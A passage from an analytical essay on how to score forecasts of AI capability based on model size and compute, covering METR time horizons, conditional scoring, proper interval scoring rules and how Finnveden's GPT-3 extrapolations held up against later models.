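Tests of work from other fields show a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, though the newer models also had better supporting software. Agents' Last Exam has over 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix reports that no model completed more than a quarter of them, and that every agent tested scored zero on the hardest tier.

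In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that it still falls well behind in places, but no longer because of simple errors, which makes the gaps harder to describe. Finnveden had expected such unevenness. He saw no reason for networks to reach human level at every task at once, and thought they would probably still be worse than people at some tasks long after transforming the economy. The gap in these results therefore counts against the claim that a model with human-level scores can do everything people can, but it doesn't show that such a model is of little use.

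### Measuring tasks in hours

METR, an independent evaluator, measures ability by how long tasks take people. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits an S-curve to the model's success rate. In terms of odds, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

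This scale has no human-level threshold and no maximum score, so it stays useful for as long as METR can find longer tasks. It also shows how reliability falls as tasks get longer. In 2025, METR found that the length of task a model completed 80% of the time was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon is 80% reliable on tasks of a little over five hours and, by the same curve, 95% reliable only on tasks of under an hour. For an employer who needs work to be right almost every time, the model is much less capable than its 27-hour horizon suggests.

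The hours also depend on whom METR times. In 2025, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, so a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an experienced employee 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

A computer can check the answers to most of the tasks, but passing such a check is easier than producing usable work. In another METR study that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without changes. Much stronger models have come out since, and METR now also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But METR plots its time horizons against release dates, and because companies don't disclose the sizes of the leading models, outsiders can't plot the same trend against parameter count.

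## How such forecasts can be scored

A projection from model size estimates how large a model must be to reach human level, not when one will, so the passage of time alone can't refute it. If a forecaster put human level at 10^13 parameters and no model has reached human level by 2026, the projection may be wrong, or developers may not have trained a model that large.

### Three errors behind one headline

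People often turn such a projection into a dated claim, for example that AI will match people on some benchmark by 2026. The claim can be wrong about how large developers will make their models, how well a model of that size will score, or how well people score.

The S-curve in the invented example gives 77% at 10^13 parameters. Suppose a forecaster assumes that people also score 77% and that somebody will train a model of that size by 2026. But in 2026 the largest model has 10^12 parameters and scores 73%, and a new study finds that people score 72%.

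| | Forecast | Outcome | Effect, in orders of magnitude of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in 2026 | 10^13 parameters | 10^12 parameters | −1.0 |
| Score at 10^12 parameters | 69% | 73% | +0.45 |
| Human score | 77% | 72% | +0.65 |

A plus sign marks an error that brought human level closer. The three errors add up to +0.1, so the claim just comes true, although the forecaster was wrong about all three parts. Only the middle row tests the curve. A scorer fills it in by conditional scoring, which means taking the size of the model that developers actually built, entering it in the forecaster's formula, and comparing the result with the model's score.

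Climate scientists have the same difficulty, because warming depends on future emissions, which nobody expects a climate model to predict. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) scored 17 old projections twice, first by comparing projected and observed warming over the same years, and then by comparing warming per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that people had caused. Ten projections agreed with observations on the first test and 14 on the second. The second test may be somewhat easier to pass, since uncertainty about the forcing widens the range that counts as agreement. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has adopted the idea and plots past projections both ways in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

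Four of the climate projections from the 1970s got the temperature about right partly by luck, because two errors cancelled. They assumed the climate responds rather strongly to forcing, but they underestimated the forcing because they left out every influence except carbon dioxide.

Conditional scoring stops working when actual conditions differ too much from the assumed ones. Hausfather and colleagues found this with a 1988 scenario in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. For AI, the conditions include the training text, the training methods and how researchers run the test. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They expected models to score 54% with simple supporting software and 87% with the best available. If they had given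 only one number without naming the software, a critic and a defender could each have picked the result that suited them.

### Points or orders of magnitude

A scorer can measure a forecast's error in benchmark points at a given model size, or in orders of magnitude of model size at a given score. On an S-curve, the same error can look small by one measure and large by the other.

In the invented example, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so with q for the score as a fraction and x for the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count,

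ln(q / (1 − q)) = 0.405 × (x − 10)

Differentiating gives the slope of the curve:

dq/dx = 0.405 × q × (1 − q)

At 50%, the slope is 0.405 × 0.25, or 10.1 points per tenfold increase in size, so a miss of 4 points is 4/10.1, or 0.40 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2.5. At 90%, the slope is 0.405 × 0.09, or 3.6 points, so the same miss is 1.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 12.

The slope changes along the curve, so these factors are approximate. Solving the equation exactly gives different factors for a model that scores 4 points less than predicted and one that scores 4 points more:

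| Predicted score | Factor from the slope | Model scores 4 points less | Model scores 4 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 12 | 9 | 23 |
| 95% | 120 | 36 | 12,000 |

Human baselines are often around 90%, where the same forecast can be off by four percentage points in score and by more than an order of magnitude in model size. A fair report gives both errors, because points are the better unit for predicting a given model's score, and orders of magnitude are better for predicting the size at which models reach a given score.

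Converting a benchmark score into model size also magnifies sampling noise. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions shifts a score near 90% by up to about 1.9 points either way in 95% of cases. A shift of 1.9 points corresponds to a factor of roughly three in model size, so a forecast that misses by less than that is not evidence against the curve.

Graphs can also mislead. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that when a forecast trails just behind a changing series, readers notice the short horizontal distance between the lines and overlook the vertical distance, which is the actual error. With size projections, the danger is usually the reverse. Near the top of an S-curve, the points are vertically close to the line, but the horizontal distance, which is the error in size, is large.

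The horizontal measure also works for models trained in different ways. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) converts each model's abilities into the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match them. Comparing that figure with the model's actual compute shows how much more or less efficient its training was than Llama 2's.

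### Advance forecasts and back-tests

The cleanest test uses a forecast published before the model existed. This requires waiting for results, so most tests are back-tests, in which the researcher already has the answers and must avoid using them. Hausfather and colleagues preferred old published climate projections to simulations of the past because modellers may have tuned their models knowing what had happened.

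A back-test is fair under three conditions:

- The researcher chooses the curve and the benchmarks before looking at the results to be predicted. Anyone who looked first could present only the minority of tasks on which Lourie and colleagues found smooth improvement.
- The held-out models are the larger ones. Holding out models at random mostly tests whether the curve can fill gaps between known points, which is much easier than extending it.
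- Nobody refits the curve after seeing how it did. A corrected curve is a new forecast and needs new models to test it.

Information can also leak through any step that uses the whole dataset, such as rescaling scores by the best result so far, so these steps have to be computed from the smaller models only. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) adds that choosing a model's design, thresholds or regions by their test results inflates its apparent skill, even if the model was never trained on the test data.

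Ruan and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions. They fitted their curves to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, based all their preprocessing on those models, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. But they kept three measures of ability partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments, and they lowered the cutoff for arithmetic after seeing that the usual one made prediction trivial, though this made their test harder. They then ran a better test by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and checking them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well.

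That success gives little support to projections from model size. The method predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, which requires building and testing the model first. Predictions from compute alone across many model families were much worse.

*Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics paper, describes a clean test of loss forecasts. The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP before training five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. All five models had losses within 1% of the predictions. Percentage errors in loss also need translating, however. Under Finnveden's compute formula for language models, a 1% error in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.26 in compute.

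Even a careful back-test involves some hindsight, because a researcher in 2026 knows which designs succeeded and which benchmarks people still care about, which nobody knew in 2020.

### Rivals a projection should beat

An accurate prediction is impressive only if a simpler method would have done worse.

**No change** assumes that the next model will score the same as the last. It is a weak rival when scores are rising fast and a strong one near the top of a benchmark. A common way to compare is the skill score:

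skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the rival)

A perfect forecast gets a skill score of 1, and one no better than its rival gets 0. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The Cybench forecast missed by 20 points and the SWE-bench forecast by only 7, but the Cybench forecast scores higher when the rival is a forecast of no change. The best SWE-bench score had already reached 71.7% around the time of the survey, so assuming no change would have missed by only 9 points, which gives a skill of 0.23. Cybench started at 35%, which gives a skill of 0.57. These scores depend heavily on the starting point. Some people in the survey saw an older SWE-bench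 score of 55%, and measured from there the skill is 0.73.

**Repeating the last step** means assuming that the next tenfold increase in model size will add as much to the score as the last one did. In the invented example, this rival forecast is the straight line, and at the next size up its prediction is too close to the S-curve's for a test to tell them apart.

**A trend by release date** does not use model size. Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasts based on release date with forecasts based on compute, using 38 models. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted the first group to predict the second, then the first two to predict the third, and so on. For the leading models, the most accurate method used release date to predict a general measure of ability, then used that measure to predict the score. Its typical error was 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 when compute replaced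 release date. When they predicted the score directly, compute was slightly more accurate, with an error of 11.9 points against 12.5 for release date. They had few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months.

Release date predicts scores well because it reflects better training methods as well as growth in compute. A projection from model size that is less accurate than the date trend may still be useful, since the date trend can't show what would happen if developers stopped increasing their spending. But it shouldn't be treated as the best guide to how the next models will perform.

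**Human forecasters** can use all of these methods as well as the news. Forecasts being compared should address the same question and be made on the same day, because a few weeks of extra information can improve a forecast more than a better curve can.

A forecast for a single task can also be compared with the average of that task's past scores. Epoch AI included this baseline in its BIG-Bench back-test, and the S-curves were more accurate.

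### Why a forecast needs an interval

Readers can't judge how serious a forecast's error is unless the forecast includes an interval. Suppose a forecaster projects human level at 10^14 parameters and models reach it at 10^13. That is a bad failure if the forecaster was nearly certain, but an error of about the expected size if the forecast was a rough guess with a range of two orders of magnitude either way.

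A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) explains that a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Counting how often the outcome falls inside a forecast interval is not proper, because forecasters can always get the best score by giving the widest possible interval.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a proper rule for intervals. For a 90% interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

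score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y lies inside the interval. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the probability left outside the interval. Lower scores are better, although Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that some authors use the opposite sign.

Anna gives an interval from 10^13.5 to 10^14.5 parameters and Ben gives one from 10^12 to 10^16. Measured in orders of magnitude, their scores are:

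| Models reach human level at | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14.2 parameters | 1 | 4 |
| 10^13 parameters | 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 | 4 |

Anna scores better with a narrower interval, but she is penalized if the outcome falls outside it. Raising the top of the interval by a small amount d always adds d to her penalty for width, and it reduces her penalty for missing by 20d if the outcome lies above the interval. The two effects balance when the chance of an outcome above the top is 1 in 20. A forecaster therefore does best on average by honestly reporting a central 90% interval, which leaves what she believes is a 5% chance of an outcome above it and a 5% chance of one below it.

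For a forecast with no interval, the related rules that Bracher and colleagues discuss reduce to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. That distance is enough to rank two forecasters who answered the same question, but not to tell whether either was overconfident.

Giving full credit for any projection "within a factor of ten" has the same flaw as counting hits. FluSight, an American flu-forecasting contest, used a rule with a similar tolerance until its 2018–19 season because officials found it easier to interpret. The rule rewarded forecasters for reporting something other than their real beliefs. The skill score is not proper either when it compares probability forecasts with a simple baseline, according to *Forecasting* (2020). It is useful for describing a record but a poor basis for awarding prizes.

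### False comfort

#### Averages

A curve that is 15 points too high on one task and 15 too low on another predicts their average perfectly. Average scores are therefore easier to predict than scores on single tasks, as *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) also found. To see how far off a curve typically is, a scorer should average the absolute errors on each task.

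A forecast's score also depends on how its predictions are weighted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares real progress with the pace in the group's own scenario. When the group averaged over categories of prediction, progress ran at 58 to 66% of the forecast pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 to 84%, partly because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The group reported both results and explained why it preferred the lower one.

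#### Correlated benchmarks

Ten successful predictions on ten benchmarks amount to fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension captures about half of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension captures nearly 80% in their own set of tests.

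If n forecast errors all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent errors. With 11 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, that is 1.3. Adding more benchmarks would never bring it above 1.4. Forecast errors are probably less correlated than the scores themselves, which all rise as models improve, but even a correlation of 0.3 leaves fewer than three independent trials out of 11.

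#### Hits remembered, misses forgotten

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* describes a hypothetical flood model that predicted ten large-scale floods when only three occurred, and whose developers never reported the false alarms. Memory can also distort a forecasting record, without any intent to deceive. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalls feeling that in earlier years she had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated how useful AI would be, but she couldn't check because she had registered no clear predictions. She registered predictions for 2025, and this time she overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated how useful AI would be.

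The remedy is to publish a complete list of forecasts. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can infer little about skill from this 48% hit rate unless they know how likely each event seemed beforehand.

Scoring too early creates a subtler bias. Once models have passed the human score on a benchmark, scorers know roughly what model size it took. For the remaining benchmarks, they know only that the required size is larger than that of any model so far. Counting only the benchmarks already passed therefore overrepresents those that models passed early, which makes projections look more pessimistic than they were.

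#### Guessed compute

For most leading models, conditional scoring must rely on estimates of size or compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calls its GPT-4 estimate speculative because it is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time, and gives it a 90% range of a factor of 31 either way. Near the middle of the invented S-curve, an error of that size moves the predicted score by about 15 points, so almost any reasonable curve would pass the test.

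When other information is scarce, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using S-curves fitted to other models. Testing an S-curve against these estimates would be circular, and Epoch AI warns users to leave them out.

### A checklist

1. What are the conditions? They should cover total or active parameters, training text, training methods, and the prompts and tools used in the test.
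2. Has anyone built a model that meets them? If not, the forecast is untested, and counts as neither a hit nor a miss.
3. What score does the original curve give for the model that developers actually built? How large is the miss in points, and in orders of magnitude?
4. Whose performance is the human line, and has anyone measured it again?
5. Did the forecaster publish before the results came in? If not, did they fix the curve, benchmarks and cutoff before looking at the larger models?
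6. Does the forecast beat no change, the last step repeated, a trend by release date, and people answering the same question?
7. Is there an interval, and how does it do under a proper scoring rule?
8. How many of the results are independent, and where is the list of misses?
9. Who supplied the size and compute figures, and did anyone infer them from benchmark scores?

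## How the GPT-3 projection and its rivals fared

Finnveden's S-curves predicted the average scores of the next large models well, up to about 60 times GPT-3's compute. His main forecast was that near-maximum scores would take at least 3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and more likely 5 to 6. Nobody has published scores on the same tests for a model trained with 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more, so the results so far mostly test the lower bound.

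### PaLM in 2022

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM was a convenient test because its ratio of training tokens to parameters was close to GPT-3's, 1.4 against 1.7. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his graph without changing the curves.

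The average over all categories was on the curve. SuperGLUE was above its own curve, common sense and reading comprehension were on theirs, and cloze and completion, Winograd-style tasks and question answering were below theirs. On HellaSwag, for example, eight times the compute raised the score only from 79.3% to 83.8%. ANLI, which he had declined to extrapolate, improved a lot.

He gave the average little importance because the category weights were arbitrary. He also thought PaLM should have done better than the curve, since two years had passed since GPT-3 and Google claimed to have improved its methods. An on-trend result therefore looked to him more like a below-trend one.

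Another bias runs in the other direction. Google did not report PaLM's loss on OpenAI's test text, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data. Kaplan's formula gives 1.52 nats for PaLM. GPT-3's points are plotted at its measured loss of about 1.8, which was worse than the formula predicts. As a result, PaLM appears nearly 50 times further along the compute axis than GPT-3, although it used only eight times the compute. If PaLM's loss was also worse than predicted, its points belong further left, where the curves are lower, and its average was above trend.

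### PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023

A year later, Finnveden repeated the exercise with two models whose developers had disclosed much less. He also switched the graph to the Chinchilla formula.

For PaLM 2 he relied on figures leaked to the broadcaster CNBC, which put the model at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. These figures imply 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but he considered anything from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 possible, depending on how well Google had used the compute. PaLM 2's average was slightly above the curve at the low end of this range and slightly below it at the high end. Its performance relative to the curves in each category was similar to PaLM's. Google had published only one-shot results, with a single solved example in the prompt, so he redrew the curves using GPT-3's and PaLM's one-shot scores.

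For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks on his graph. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC, a set of school science questions, and below it on WinoGrande and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Its HellaSwag score was as expected, and its average across the four was right on the trend.

Again he thought it should have been higher, given better algorithms and the extra training OpenAI had done after pretraining. He concluded that GPT-4 might be slightly under trend, though the evidence was very noisy and came from four nearly solved benchmarks. In the comments, he estimated from his updated graph that reaching 90% of the maximum would take about one order of magnitude more compute, and 95% about three. Counting from GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. One commenter wanted him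 to replace the S-curves with the broken power law of Caballero and colleagues, but he worried that the points were far too noisy for a curve that depends so heavily on the last few.

### Open models of known size

Since 2024, developers have released open models with published sizes and token counts, so their training compute no longer has to be guessed. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is especially useful because it reports results for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on all four of the GPT-4 benchmarks, using the same set-up for both models. The last column applies Finnveden's normalisation, with a maximum of 99% for WinoGrande and 100% for the others.

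| Model | Compute (FLOP) | ARC | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | DROP (F1) | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 51.5% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 36.5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | 96.3% | 87.5% | 95.3% | 80.9 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 95.3% | 84.9% | 88.9% | 89.0 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 95.3% | 85.2% | 89.2% | 86.0 | 0.84 |

(F1 measures how far an answer overlaps with the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

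GPT-4's average was on Finnveden's curve, so an S-curve through the GPT-3 and GPT-4 averages reasonably approximates it. This curve gives 0.74 at DeepSeek-V3's compute and 0.90 at Llama's, which puts DeepSeek-V3 11 points above trend and Llama 5 points below. If GPT-3 is plotted where Finnveden put it, at one-sixth of the compute used here, the gaps shrink to 6 and 4 points.

Llama used more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored about the same. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and differences in training text account for some of this gap in compute. Compute alone is no longer a good predictor of how two models from different developers will rank on these tests.

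The same curve gives a rough estimate of the shortfall that Finnveden suspected. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, 27 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. If training efficiency doubled every eight months, GPT-4's effective compute was about ten times its actual compute, and it should have averaged 0.95. Part of that gain is the Chinchilla correction, which his 2023 graph already included. With only a threefold gain left over, the expected average is 0.91, still above GPT-4's actual 0.87. But Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain enough to account for a difference of this size.

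By 2026, scores on these tests had almost stopped changing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares five open models before post-training. They scored 89 to 91% on HellaSwag, 79 to 85% on WinoGrande and 84 to 85% on PIQA, similar to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama in 2024. NVIDIA's model had the best score of the five on competition mathematics, 82% against 58 to 68% for the others, and the worst on WinoGrande and PIQA.

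NVIDIA generated practice questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks. In a trial run, training on them added 11 points on GPQA and less than 2 on common-sense questions. A model trained on synthetic versions of benchmark questions no longer meets Finnveden's condition of seeing only a few examples.

### The same model, 51% or 93%

The way researchers pose a question can affect a model's score more than several orders of magnitude of compute. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.3% on the high-school part of RACE, barely above GPT-3's 46.8%. In NVIDIA's comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of the same model, scored 93.2% on RACE.

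The likely reason is the test format. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on many multiple-choice benchmarks by measuring how probable each option was as a continuation of the question, so the model never saw the options side by side. Testers can instead list all the options and ask for a letter. In 2024 Łukasz Borchmann showed that much of the apparent difficulty of ARC's harder set comes from the first format, and that switching to the second raises models above the human score on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions.

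In NVIDIA's comparison, all five models score about 50% on OpenBookQA, well below GPT-3's 65.4% in 2020. The lower scores don't mean that the models know less school science, because OpenAI had adjusted GPT-3's probabilities for how common each answer is in general, and NVIDIA used a different adjustment. Similarly, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives Trinity Large 65.4% on ARC without examples, although the model does as well as the others on HellaSwag.

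This casts doubt on GPT-4's result on ARC, the one test where it clearly beat Finnveden's curve. If OpenAI showed GPT-4 the options together, part of the jump from 51.5% to 96.3% came from the format. Without ARC, GPT-4's average would have been below trend.

### Where models crossed the human lines

The next table shows how close models have come to the human scores on Finnveden's tests from a prompt alone. Where no model in these comparisons has reached the human score, the table gives the closest model whose compute is known or estimated. The last two columns give each model's compute in orders of magnitude above GPT-3, measured first from GPT-3's actual compute and then from the lower figure on Finnveden's graphs.

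| Test | Human score | Model | Score | From real compute | From lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | 57% (college applicants) | GPT-3 | 65.2% | 0 | 0 |
| RACE (high school) | 69.4% (crowd workers) | Gopher | 71.6% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA | 79.7% | PaLM | 81.4% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| DROP | 96.4 | DeepSeek-V3, tuned | 91.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
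| WinoGrande | 94.0% | Nemotron-4 340B | 89.5% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 94.9% | Llama 3.1 405B | 85.9% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

(The DROP score comes from *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025), which compares several chatbots. The people who took TriviaQA had documents in front of them, while PaLM answered from memory.)

Models passed the three easier human-level thresholds within ten times GPT-3's actual compute. They had still not passed the four harder ones, all above 90%, at about 100 times. On PIQA, scores rose only three points with 120 times the compute, although the later models were tested without examples.

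Some of these scores are probably too high because the benchmarks overlapped with the training text. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) flagged 85% of HellaSwag as overlapping and estimated that this raised the 405-billion-parameter model's score by 14 points. The figures for PIQA were 55% and 8 points. WinoGrande had almost no overlap and no estimated gain. These estimates compare scores on the full test with scores on the unflagged questions. The unflagged questions may be harder, so the estimates are closer to upper limits on the inflation than to corrections.

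Training a model on a particular test gets there sooner. Google's ST-MoE scored 96.1% on WinoGrande in 2022 after practising on that dataset.

Finnveden's lower bound of three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 has held so far, whichever figure is used for GPT-3's compute. Llama 3.1 405B, at 120 times GPT-3's compute, was still well short of the maximum. The lower figure for GPT-3 makes the test stricter, because it puts Gemini Ultra, with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly three orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Gemini Ultra scored only 87.8% on HellaSwag and 82.4 on DROP.

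The likelier range of 5 to 6 orders of magnitude remains unresolved. More recent open models have not used more training compute than Llama. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of Llama's total. GPT-6 Astra, at almost 10^27 FLOP, is about 3.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's actual compute and 4.3 above the lower figure. OpenAI no longer reports HellaSwag or WinoGrande, but if Astra scored near the maximum on them, the forecast of 5 to 6 orders would have been too high by either count.

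### A forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Stephen McAleese published a forecast of the model. He guessed its training compute at 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP and used scaling laws to turn that into a loss of 1.87. A straight line fitted to earlier models' losses and MMLU scores then gave a predicted MMLU score of 79.4%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

McAleese predicted a score of 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. He called this an 8.1% error and considered the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that predictions of scores near the top should be judged by the share of wrong answers. McAleese had predicted 20.6% wrong answers, about 50% more than GPT-4's 13.6%.

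His forecast does better when scored with Epoch AI's later estimate of GPT-4's compute, about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times his guess. With that figure, the published Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.83. At that loss, a line through GPT-3's result and his own prediction gives a score of about 88%, less than two points too high. His main error was underestimating how much OpenAI would spend.

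The test was still easy because it went less than two orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. McAleese noted that nearly all his data came from 2020 and 2021, so he could have made the forecast two years earlier. He doubted that anyone could make such a forecast more than five years ahead.

### Forecasting contests on MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind for people with strong forecasting records. The blog Planned Obsolescence recounts how they did on two benchmarks:

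| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had considered a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower, and his impression was that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues.

A projection from model size did far worse than the forecasters. In the paper that introduced MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues observed that accuracy rose very slowly with size. They calculated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%, the score their doctoral student got. They correctly took this as a sign that progress would have to come from better algorithms.

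Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark in 2022, up from 8.8% for PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model it was built from. Further training on scientific and mathematical text, together with written reasoning, raised the score to 33.6% with a single answer per problem, and a majority vote over many answers raised it the rest of the way. The two models were the same size, so a curve plotted against parameters could not have shown the improvement. The MMLU result does not fit such a curve either, because Chinchilla achieved it with 40% of GPT-3's parameters.

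Forecasts improved once people had seen these results. In mid-2022, Steinhardt registered new predictions for the following July. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle. By his account, machine learning researchers also did reasonably well on both benchmarks in a tournament later in 2022, while the generalist forecasters again underestimated progress.

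Both groups in that tournament badly underestimated spending, the input McAleese also got wrong. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100–180 million. Astra's 10^27 operations would cost around $400 million even if a dollar now bought ten times as much computing as Finnveden assumed in 2020.

### Extrapolating over release dates

Pimpale and colleagues made a forecast in early 2025 that needs no assumption about spending. It fits a straight line to the leading models' Elo ratings by release date. These ratings rank chatbots by which answers users prefer. An S-curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple tools and 62% with the best public ones, so they made a separate forecast for each kind of tool.

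The results below are from the end of 2025, within weeks of their target date. The survey is the 421-person one that Epoch AI reported.

| Benchmark | Simple software | Best software | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |

The trend line missed the best results by 6 points on one benchmark and 16 on the other. This mechanical extrapolation was therefore slightly more accurate than the median person, but two benchmarks are too few to show that it usually would be.

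Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored reasoning models and might be too conservative. Its forecast for Cybench did turn out too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the best models solved about 74% of the problems by late 2025 using only a command line, which was also far above the forecast for simple software. The gap between simple and elaborate software had shrunk from nearly 30 points to fewer than ten, a change that no trend fitted to earlier models would have shown.

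They also forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which experts score 1. They expected AI to score 0.73 in January 2026 and to reach the experts' level around December 2026, with a 95% interval for that date from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval is almost eight years wide, which fairly reflects how little data they had but makes it hard for the forecast to be wrong.

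### The projections side by side

The table lists the main projections in order of publication, along with competing forecasts. In several rows, no premise has failed yet because nobody has built the projected model. In others, the error came from the forecaster's wrong guess about an input, not from the curve.

| Forecast | Axis | Human line or target | Forecast value | Outcome | Premise that failed |
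|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2017 | Perplexity | Sentences that crowd workers accept as human | Perplexity of 12, in 10–20 years | Readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones in 2020 | Fixed human line |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2019 | Data and parameters | Better than people on five tasks | 0.7–146 billion parameters | Roughly right for images, unclear elsewhere | Fixed methods |
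| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Compute | 5% error on ImageNet, and similar targets | $100 billion for ImageNet | CoCa got to 9% error with about a twelfth of the projected compute | Fixed methods |
| Branwen, 2020 | Compute | People predicting web text | 2.2 million times GPT-3 | A model with 125 million parameters already beat people | Fixed human line |
| Cotra, 2020 | Parameters | A transformative model | About 3 × 10^14 parameters | Untested; the Chinchilla correction raised the compute estimate by 2.5 orders of magnitude | None yet |
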